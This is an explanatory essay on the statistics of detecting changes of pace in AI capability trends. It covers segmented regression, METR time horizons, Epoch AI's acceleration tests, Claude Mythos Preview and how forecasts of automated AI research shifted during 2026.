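After a change of level, progress continues at the old pace from a higher starting point. A one-off gain of one doubling brings every later milestone forward by one doubling time. After a change of slope, the gain keeps growing. The two can look the same for months, because both begin with a model above the old line.

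### Fitting a line with a break

Segmented regression allows for both kinds of change in one equation:

y = a + bt + J × [t > c] + d × max(0, t − c) + e

c is the date of the break, and the square bracket equals 1 after that date and 0 before it. J is the jump in level, d is the change in slope, and e is noise. If J is zero, the line bends at c without jumping.

A line with a break always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) therefore adds a penalty for every parameter:

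BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

RSS is the sum of the squared residuals, n the number of observations and k the number of parameters. The analyst chooses the line with the lowest BIC. A bend adds two parameters, its date and the change in slope, so to lower the BIC it has to reduce RSS by more than about a third with 13 observations and by more than about 47% with five.

For the five example models, the best-fitting bend is a slowdown in early 2025, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, after which the horizon doubles every 122 days. The bend reduces the squared residuals by 41%, but BIC penalizes its extra parameters and is still slightly better for the straight line.

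BIC is a lenient test with so few observations. If five values came from a straight line with independent noise, adding a bend at a date fixed in advance would still reduce the squared residuals by 47% or more in 31% of samples. With 13 observations, the BIC rule is about as strict as an ordinary 5% test for a bend at a date fixed in advance, which is too lenient if the analyst searched for the date.

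Searching for the date of a break makes false breaks more common, because each extra date tested is another chance to mistake noise for a break. The econometrician Donald Andrews worked out in 1993 how much stricter the test has to be. When an analyst searches the middle 70% of a long series for a shift in its average, the usual test statistic has to exceed about 8.8 instead of 3.84, so the change has to be about three standard errors instead of two. An analyst who searches but keeps the 3.84 threshold will find a break in roughly a third of series that have none. The result applies directly to a random walk, where a change of pace is a shift in the average step.

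Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron later extended such tests to series with several breaks at unknown dates. Analysts usually require each segment to contain a minimum share of the data, often 15%. With 13 models, a segment could then contain only two, and a line fits any two points perfectly.

Picking the break date by looking at a graph has the same effect as a formal search, although nobody counts the dates the analyst rejected by eye. The analyst can avoid this problem by using a date from outside the series, such as the release date of the first reasoning model, or by testing the suspected break only on later data.

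### How many new observations it takes

Even when the date of a change of pace is known, the change takes time to detect. The next table shows the chance that the slopes before and after the break differ significantly at the 5% level. It is based on ten observations before the break, one per old doubling time, with independent noise of half a doubling. New observations arrive at the same spacing, and the analyst fits a separate line to them, which allows for a jump as well as a new slope.

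| New observations | If the pace doubles | If the pace rises 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 7% |
| 3 | 70% | 12% |
| 4 | 97% | 22% |
| 5 | over 99% | 37% |
| 7 | over 99% | 72% |
| 8 | over 99% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99% | 95% |

Four new observations are therefore enough to detect a doubled pace almost every time, while detecting a 1.3-fold pace takes about seven. If the old doubling time was seven months, collecting four observations at this spacing takes more than two years, and collecting seven takes about four years. The numbers are this high partly because the analysis allows for a jump. An analyst who could rule out a jump would detect a doubled pace about 80% of the time from two new observations.

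If shocks last, as in a random walk, small changes in pace are much harder to detect. With lasting shocks of half a doubling per step, an analyst with four new steps still detects a doubled pace about 86% of the time. But the chance of detecting a pace 1.3 times the old one never exceeds about 44%, because the nine steps before the break leave the old pace uncertain by 17%, and new data can't reduce that uncertainty.

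### The acceleration of 2024

The first reports of a faster pace came with METR's original time-horizon results in March 2025. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025), citing *Nature*, gives a doubling time of three months for 2024, compared with seven months since 2019.

The 2024 figure rested on only about six models, enough to hint at a change of this size but not much more. If they came out two months apart and had the usual noise of half a doubling, the slope through them would have a standard error of 42% of the old pace. A three-month doubling time would then differ from the old pace by 3.2 standard errors, just above the threshold of 2.8 from Student's t for six observations. This calculation does not account for someone having picked 2024 as the starting point after seeing the data.

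Later models mostly supported the hint, as in METR's estimate of an 89-day doubling time for the period since 2024. Epoch AI looked for a break in two measures and found that the best score on the ECI grew 90% faster from April 2024, while METR's time horizon grew 40% faster from October 2024. Progress sped up on both measures, but the breaks are six months apart and the speedup is about twice as large on the ECI.

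The pace before the break is harder to measure than the pace after it. In Epoch AI's table, only four models set records between March 2022 and the break in April 2024, and their scores have intervals 13 to 18 points wide. The interval for o1, which came out in December 2024, is 4 points wide. The record also rose only 1.5 points in the 13 months before the break, from GPT-4's 125.8 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo's score in April 2024. A slightly different start date or a revised score for GPT-3.5 could therefore change the estimated acceleration considerably.

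A real acceleration can also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Developers initially used a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning and could increase that share quickly, but they can't continue to do so once it makes up a large part of the total. The post therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which would be a second break in a segmented regression.

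### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of the 2024 acceleration. It covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with t as the number of years since the first observation:

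| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can jump and change once |
| Piecewise line | A straight line or one with a single bend, chosen by BIC | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
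| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises, depending on p |
| Exponential | a + beᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

The time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, so the exponential curve there means that the doubling time itself keeps shrinking.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to an early part of the series, with at least four or five data points, and measured its errors in predicting later models. It then added one observation and repeated the process until the data ran out. This expanding-window validation resembles real forecasting, and it penalises a curve that bends to fit noise. Epoch AI chose the average error over the next six months as its main criterion before comparing the results.

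The choice of data could also have created an apparent acceleration. If developers release models more often, a chart of releases has more points in recent years, which can look like faster progress. Epoch AI therefore prepared each series in four ways. One used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two assigned a value to every day, using either the best score available that day or a line drawn between successive records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

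As a last check on close results, Epoch AI left out single observations, or blocks of 10% of the days, and noted whether the ranking changed. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. This standard is deliberately loose, since with 20 or fewer observations a curve only has to beat the winner in one trial. Epoch AI calls the technique approximate and doesn't treat it as a formal test.

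Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and separating reasoning models from other models predicted the measures best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This split has an advantage over most claims of a break because it depends on the type of model, not on a search for the best-fitting date. However, reasoning models arrived at about the same time as more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so we can't tell from the split which of these caused the change.

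The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a straight line fitted it best. Models get only five attempts at each task there and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. WeirdML V2 also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a real change.

The three positive results are less independent than they seem. Many of the same models appear in all three series, and the measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well. The results are good evidence that progress on such tasks sped up once, around late 2024, but much weaker evidence of exactly how much it sped up. Epoch AI concludes that it can't identify a precise growth rate because several accelerating curves also predicted well.

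An independent reanalysis of METR's data compared a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that eventually levels off. All four fitted the data up to December 2025 about equally well, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month. The choice among the four depends mostly on what the analyst believed beforehand.

A METR researcher replied that the comparison had left out the older models, back to GPT-2. The researcher expected a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law to fit that longer history best. When the analyst added the older models, the four curves became even harder to tell apart. The data also had a visible bend around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, that no single smooth curve fit well.

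This exchange conflicts less with Epoch AI's study than it seems to. In Epoch AI's comparison, a trend with a break predicted best, and none of the four curves here had a break. The two studies also used different tests. The reanalysis scored each curve on how well it predicted individual results left out of the data. Since it also gave every model its own deviation from the trend, each prediction probably depended mostly on the same model's other results, whatever the shape of the curve. Predicting later models is a harder test of the trend. Neither study is enough to determine whether the pace will now stay constant or keep rising.

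### Claude Mythos Preview

The dispute over a second acceleration began with one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic had fitted a line to the AECI scores of the eight models that had led its own series up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it, which put the model about five months ahead of the trend.

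Noise alone is unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's score. If the eight earlier models were evenly spaced, a 95% prediction interval for the next one would extend 3.1 times the typical residual on either side of the trend. Mythos Preview would fall inside it only if that residual were at least 1.9 points. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the launch, describes the earlier scores as a stable, straight trend, which suggests less scatter than that.

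The size of the change in slope is much less clear, because it depends on where the break is. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports two calculations by Anthropic. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With a break one model later, at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. In the second calculation, Mythos Preview is the only record-setter after the break, so only two points determine the new slope.

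Those two data points also show how much the measured pace depends on dates. The analysis estimates a gain of about 8 points from Anthropic's graph, but a slope of 67.4 points per year would require a gain of 11 over the 61 days between the two announcements. Either the gain was larger than it looks on the graph, or Anthropic dated Mythos Preview earlier than its announcement. If the pace were measured over a full year, dating the newest model two months too early would make it look about 20% faster.

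Claude Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards and scored only 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual error. It scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it set no record and had no effect on Anthropic's slope ratio. Its score is weak evidence for some readers' conclusion that the underlying pace had not changed, because much of the work on Opus 4.7 was probably complete before Mythos Preview could have helped with it. But the score does show that the jump did not extend to every new Claude model.

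### A step or a faster trend

These scores could reflect a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, perhaps because Anthropic trained an unusually large model, followed by progress at the old pace. Or the whole trend could have become steeper in late 2025. The table shows how far above the old trend line scores would be in each case. The steeper trend starts in October 2025 and has 1.9 times the old slope, the figure METR later estimated.

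| Model | Step in April 2026 | Faster trend since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 0 points | about 4 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | about 6 points | about 6 points |
| A record-setter in October 2026 | about 6 points | about 12 points |

Mythos Preview's score fits a step and a faster trend equally well. Earlier scores stayed close to a straight line up to Opus 4.6, which favours a step, but they would also fit a faster trend that began only in early 2026. The scores of later models are therefore the most useful evidence for telling the two apart.

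A single step can produce a slope ratio similar to the later estimates that seemed to support the faster trend. If a series jumps by 5.8 points in the middle of a year and otherwise keeps gaining 13.6 points a year, a separate line fitted to that year has a slope about 1.6 times the old one. If the new line has to join the old one at the start of the year, the ratio is about 1.5. In its technical description of Claude Haiku 5.5, published later in 2026, Anthropic estimated the ratio at 1.7, which is hardly more than a single step would produce.

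METR then added unreleased models to its analysis. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the unreleased models that raised the estimate from 1.7 include three whose training ended between July and October 2026.

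The rise in the ratio is better evidence for the faster trend than the ratio alone. Under a pure step, the ratio should fall as later models dilute the jump, but it rose. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone fit a step at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but argues that METR's chart rules this out once it includes the internal models. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, which counts against a larger training budget as the explanation.

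"Rules out" is still too strong. METR's interval is wide compared with the difference between 1.7 and 1.9, and it includes a ratio of 1.6. The evidence for choosing between the two readings comes from only a few models, all from one company. That company also decides which unfinished or unreleased models to include, so the internal series may not follow the same rules as the public one. The faster trend now seems more likely than a single step, but it could be some of each, as Epoch AI found for reasoning models in 2024.

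### The range behind 1.9

METR's interval excludes a ratio of 1, so the noise it covers can't easily explain the acceleration. But the result varies more with the method than the interval suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. A ratio of 1.1 is almost no acceleration, and ordinary data would take years to reveal it. METR's overall judgement allows for this variation better than the interval does, because METR says it would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

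Bot Mutiny reports that including models from all developers lowers METR's estimate to 1.4, just below the lower end of the interval for Anthropic alone. METR gives two possible explanations. The scores may understate Anthropic's progress before October 2025, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores would be misleading. The estimate of 1.9 would be too high under the first explanation but could be right under the second.

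A total pooled across developers can accelerate even if no single developer does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. A capability index for all developers can change pace in the same way when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

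METR lists other reasons its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI consists largely of tasks that a computer can grade, so the acceleration may not extend to less clearly defined work. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio measured against it. The estimate could instead be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and an average since October 2025 would partly hide that rise.

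thezvi notes that, before the study, METR's own team did not expect a substantial acceleration and Ryan Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. These low expectations make it less likely that METR chose its methods to reach a high figure. They also support an estimate somewhat below 1.9, because a short series should only partly shift a well-founded prior.

Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Even people who had seen that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The published interval therefore depends partly on METR's judgement about which analysis to prefer, and readers don't have the full data to make that choice themselves.

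The uncertainty matters because Anthropic used a factor of two as a reference point. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the document had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The speed of research and the slope of a benchmark index are different quantities, but both estimates are so close to two that, with an error of several tenths or more, the true value could be on either side. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise says only that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

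Anthropic has not disputed the main finding. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. In the post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also promised an analysis by Anthropic in the following weeks.

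New models will provide a better test than another analysis of the same ones. If Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the old pace has returned, a line fitted from October 2025 should be about 1.4 times as steep as the old trend by April 2027 and 1.2 times as steep by October 2027. If the trend became steeper, the ratio should stay near 1.9.

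## From an estimated period to a forecast date

A forecaster who has settled on a pace still has to turn it into a date. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the waiting time is the number of doublings left multiplied by the doubling time:

waiting time = log₂(threshold / present level) × doubling time

Suppose the present time horizon is 16 hours, the longest that METR's tasks can measure reliably. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away. At the five-model example's 109 days per doubling, the wait is 369 days, and the 95% interval of 79 to 174 days per doubling gives a range of about 270 to 590 days. A working year of 2,000 hours is 7.0 doublings away, or about 760 days, with a range of 550 to 1,210. The range for the year is about twice as wide because the same error in the doubling time is multiplied by about twice as many doublings.

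METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so the last 2.5 of the 3.4 doublings needed to reach a working month are beyond the range it has tested. METR would need longer tasks to confirm that a model had reached the threshold.

### A range of dates

The line through the five models reaches 16 hours on 10 April 2026 and 167 hours on 14 April 2027. Adding the waiting times above to the first date gives a range from January to November 2027. That range is too narrow because it treats the date of the 16-hour horizon as known, although a different slope would have moved that date as well.

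A better calculation allows for errors in the level and slope of the line together. It keeps every date x that satisfies

|y* − a − bx| ≤ t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Sxx)

Here y* is the logarithm of the threshold, a + bx is the fitted line, t is the Student-t multiplier (3.18), and s is the standard deviation of the residuals (0.314 doublings). The 1 under the root accounts for how far a future model may fall from the line; without it, the range would cover only the uncertainty in the trend.

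The table compares this with the two random walks, which start from the 12 hours measured for Claude Opus 4.6 and use Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors.

| Assumption about the noise | Central date for 167 hours | 95% range, trend only | 95% range with future noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent deviations from a line | April 2027 | October 2026 to April 2028 | September 2026 to May 2028 |
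| Random walk, one shock of equal size per release | February 2027 | October 2026 to December 2027 | September 2026 to April 2028 |
| Random walk, shocks grow with elapsed time | February 2027 | August 2026, no practical end | June 2026, no practical end |

Future noise hardly matters under the first assumption, since a typical deviation of 0.31 doublings shifts the date by only 34 days. It matters more under the second, where new shocks accumulate and make the late end of the forecast range four months later. Forecasts also usually concern the first model to pass a threshold. If several models are close to the threshold, the one with the most favorable deviation will pass it first, probably somewhat before the central date.

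### Level, pace, threshold and shape

The forecast date depends on the starting level, the doubling time, the threshold and the shape of growth. The next table shows the effect of changing each one separately from the basic case of 369 days.

| What changes | Alternative | Wait in days |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 32 hours or 8 hours instead of 16 | 260 or 478 |
| Doubling time | 79 or 174 days instead of 109 | 267 or 589 |
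| Threshold, length | 2,000 hours instead of 167 | 759 |
| Threshold, reliability | 80% success instead of 50% | 587 to 731 |
| Shape of growth | Each doubling takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last | 327 or 415 |

METR's usual uncertainty for a single model is a factor of two in the starting level, but it can be much larger. Lee gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which spans 3.7 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the example's pace.

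A forecast's threshold depends on the success rate required, although forecasts often leave this out. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) put the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons at two doublings, or 14 months at the pace METR had then measured. For Claude Opus 4.6 the gap is about 3.3 doublings, because its 80% horizon is only a tenth of its 50% horizon. At the faster pace of 109 days per doubling, requiring 80% success instead of 50% still delays the forecast date by about 12 months.

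### METR's one-month forecast

METR tested the sensitivity of such a forecast date in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It chose a one-month horizon partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with that horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as a person does.

For each source of error, METR altered its data at random 10,000 times and recorded the date when the refitted trend reached 167 hours. It resampled the tasks, the test runs and the models in separate analyses. It also varied the settings of the curve fit in one analysis and, in another, multiplied every task's length by a random factor to imitate the variation in human completion times.

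The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The basic formula gives nearly the same date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and reaching 167 hours from there takes 7.4 doublings. At 212 days per doubling, the horizon would reach 167 hours in June 2029.

METR also extended the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which put about half the probability in late 2026 and 2027, but it had little confidence in that version because it was based on only seven frontier models. Yet the example's later models give April 2027, more than a year before the start of METR's main interval, which assumed that the long-run trend would continue. METR had said that this interval left out most of its uncertainty, which came from future changes in the trend and differences between test tasks and real work, so the random alterations measured only the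 smaller part.

### When doublings get easier or harder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, tries to account for changes in the trend. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) predicts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a leading developer's entire coding staff. The model starts with METR's trend and a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then allows for slower growth in computing power and labour, AI that speeds up AI research, and doublings that become easier or harder as horizons lengthen.

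That last adjustment depends on a parameter called the doubling difficulty growth factor. If the first doubling takes time D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before, N doublings take

D × (1 − rᴺ) / (1 − r)

The model applies the factor to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The formula above applies it directly to time, which is equivalent while effective compute grows at a constant rate. When r is below 1, the total cannot exceed D/(1 − r), so the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date. With r at 0.9 and a first doubling of 109 days, that happens after 1,090 days.

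| Each doubling compared with the last (r) | Days to one month | Days to one year | Days to three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 289 | 430 | 464 |
| 0.9 | 327 | 567 | 647 |
| 1.0 | 369 | 759 | 932 |
| 1.1 | 415 | 1,027 | 1,372 |
| 1.2 | 465 | 1,396 | 2,046 |

The factor makes little difference to the wait for a one-month horizon. For a horizon of three working years, which Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project initially set as his requirement, it can change the wait from 15 months to more than five years.

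The argument for a factor below 1 is that some future AI will outperform people on tasks of any length. Its horizon would be infinite, and growth with a constant doubling time would never reach it. This seems right, but it only shows that growth must speed up eventually, which could happen before or after the horizon reaches the forecast's threshold.

Thomas Kwa, a main author on METR's paper, accepted the argument but objected that hardly any data constrain the factor, even though changing it could move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. An author of the model largely agreed with Kwa's list of limitations and asked what better method there was. Another reply noted that the model also allows doublings to get harder, so the date could be even later. With a factor of exactly 1, the model author's other settings gave 2035.

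Kwa's objection is hard to answer with a short series. In the five-model example, the doubling times implied by neighbouring models are 50, 137, 188 and 63 days, which could fit almost any factor. A single factor also can't represent a local change in difficulty, such as the nearly flat stretch that Fithian and his co-author found between 2 and 30 minutes.

### How the forecasts moved

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later than its April model had placed it. The shift came mostly from treating automated research differently, and less from new data.

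The next revision, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), went the other way and cut the estimated doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for his colleague Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

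The basic formula roughly shows how much each change mattered. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 1.2 hours, so three working years were 12.3 doublings away. Those doublings take 68 months at the old doubling time and 49 at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the threshold to one year removes 1.6 doublings and cuts the wait to 43 months. The shorter doubling time shortens the wait by about 18 months and the lower threshold by about six. The full model gives earlier dates because it also includes acceleration.

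By August the group had conceded much of the case against time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would do, and that people disagree strongly about how far doublings will speed up. The group gave most weight instead to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a developer's programmers. Its simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

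waiting time = log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Reaching the target would take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of about May 2028. Raising the target to 32, the full model's median, adds less than four months, so the choice of target matters much less than it did for time horizons.

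The present level of uplift now matters more. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from it would lengthen the wait to 44 months. A survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026 gave an average of 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months.

The doubling time is also uncertain. Staff estimates of uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of the company's trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly because colleagues he respected thought progress was slower. These adjustments were a sensible way to treat a trend between two surveys, but they make the result depend largely on judgement.

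Kokotajlo found it striking that uplift, revenue and time horizons all led to about the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person guessed the parameters for all three. The authors acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

In November METR's report on faster progress at Anthropic changed the forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took it to mean that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of this below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast. They now expected a superhuman AI researcher, good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers, in 2027. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030.

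Their methods still gave different dates. Extending recent growth in the AI's judgement about research gave July or September 2027, while extending staff reports of uplift gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulated futures in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026 gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May made the date later, because it ruled out many of the fastest-growing futures.

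A measurement this surprising may mean that the model is wrong or that the measurement is too high. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model. But METR's range for the overall pace was wide, and selecting futures by a single value ignores much of that uncertainty.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also moved strongly towards earlier dates, if one takes the report at face value. Others moved less. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He warned that small changes in acceleration can shift these dates greatly. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Cotra of METR thought the debate urgently needed more and better concrete evidence.

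### Borrowing information from outside the series

When a history is short, outside information can make a forecast less sensitive to the latest value. Shrinkage does this by pulling an estimate towards a prior value, with weights that depend on precision:

combined slope = w × estimated slope + (1 − w) × prior slope

w = (1/SE²) / (1/SE² + 1/SD²)

SE is the standard error of the estimate, and SD is the standard deviation of the prior. The less precise the estimate, the closer the result is to the prior.

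Suppose the prior on the slope has a mean of 0.0048 doublings per day, from METR's earlier doubling time of 207 days. Its standard deviation is 0.002, which is a judgement about how much the pace might have changed.

| Method | Doubling time from the five models | Weight on the five models | Combined doubling time | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 109 days | 77% | 122 days | 100 to 158 days |
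| Random walk, shocks grow with elapsed time | 97 days | 28% | 157 days | 103 to 330 days |

Combining the estimates with the prior changes the random walk's doubling time from the shorter of the two to the longer, because its standard error is three times that of least squares and the prior therefore moves it more. The random walk's interval now has a useful upper limit, but nearly all of that improvement comes from the prior. Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they treat the standard errors as known. The combined estimates put the wait from 16 to 167 hours at 413 days with least squares and 531 days with the random walk.

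Pooling gets the prior from many similar series. An analyst estimates each series' growth rate, then uses the average of the rates as the prior slope and their variance, minus the part due to estimation error, as the prior variance. It is hard to decide which series are similar enough to include. The costs of transistors and solar modules fell far more slowly than AI time horizons have grown, so their average rate would be a poor prior slope for AI.

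The noise in other series may be more useful than their growth rates, as with the forecast errors that Farmer and Lafond pooled. If similar evidence confirmed the example's noise level of 0.314 doublings, the Student-t multiplier of 3.18 would fall to 1.96, and the least-squares interval would narrow from 79–174 days to 89–142. This would require no assumption about how fast AI should improve.

A prior based on an outdated trend can hide a real change. If the true doubling time had fallen from 207 days to 104, the random-walk version would give an average estimate of about 162 days, and the least-squares version about 117. The random-walk version gives the prior more weight when the recent data are noisy, as they are likely to be just after a change. A forecaster can check for a conflict by comparing the prior slope with the slope of the recent data. In the example, they differ by 1.9 times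 their combined standard error, which casts some doubt on the old pace but is not enough to reject it.

Cotra's 2020 forecast of advanced AI, with a median of 2050, shows how much a bad prior can distort a forecast date. A comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective which found that her assumptions about spending and the price of computing had held up well. But she had assumed, mainly from one paper about one image-recognition task, that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% a year to a 243-fold improvement.

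### Benchmarks and real work

Every calculation so far assumes that METR's time horizon is the right quantity to forecast. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the futurist Naam compared benchmark trends with records of AI performance on research work inside Google and OpenAI. At 80% success, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

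Naam derived the benchmark estimates from the ECI, using the rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. These estimates were 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google one. A factor of 33 is 5.0 doublings, or 550 days at the example's pace. The 95% range for a one-month horizon was about 320 days wide, so the choice of measure moves the forecast date by more than sampling error does.

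Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on how long generally skilled people take, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applies, the OpenAI gap shrinks to 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. Naam acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* both expected a gap between benchmarks and real work, though not one this large.

Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin points out that METR's tasks have automatic scoring, seldom punish mistakes and involve no other agents, and objects that the human times come from a very small and unrepresentative group of people. These criticisms are strongest against treating a horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. If horizons on other tasks are shorter by a constant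 factor, they reach every milestone later but have the same doubling time.

Naam's claim about growth therefore matters more for a long forecast. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied, so it was falling further behind both. If that continued, both the benchmark's level and its doubling time would be wrong for real work.

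With one value a month, the four months from June to October give only five observations. These could distinguish a doubling every 109 days from no growth only if their scatter around the trend were less than about 0.28 doublings. Internal records that cover many tasks might be that precise. But researchers may give a better model harder work, which would hold down its success rate at each task length even if its ability were growing quickly.

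In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania used Naam's chart to answer a critic who argued that METR's horizons, the ECI and other benchmarks pointed to very short timelines. Naam has been more cautious. In an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he argued that AI's effect on its own development would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, but added that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be making the same mistake.

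Measures of real work also disagree. Anthropic's staff surveys imply rapid growth in uplift, and Lifland and colleagues extend them to get a forecast of mid-2028, though they warn that self-reports may be too optimistic. OpenAI's task records suggest much slower growth. The two sources come from different companies and measure different things, since a programmer can save a lot of time with an AI that often fails on its own. Forecasts of when AI will speed up programming should therefore rely more on uplift, and forecasts of when it can work unsupervised should rely more on task records.
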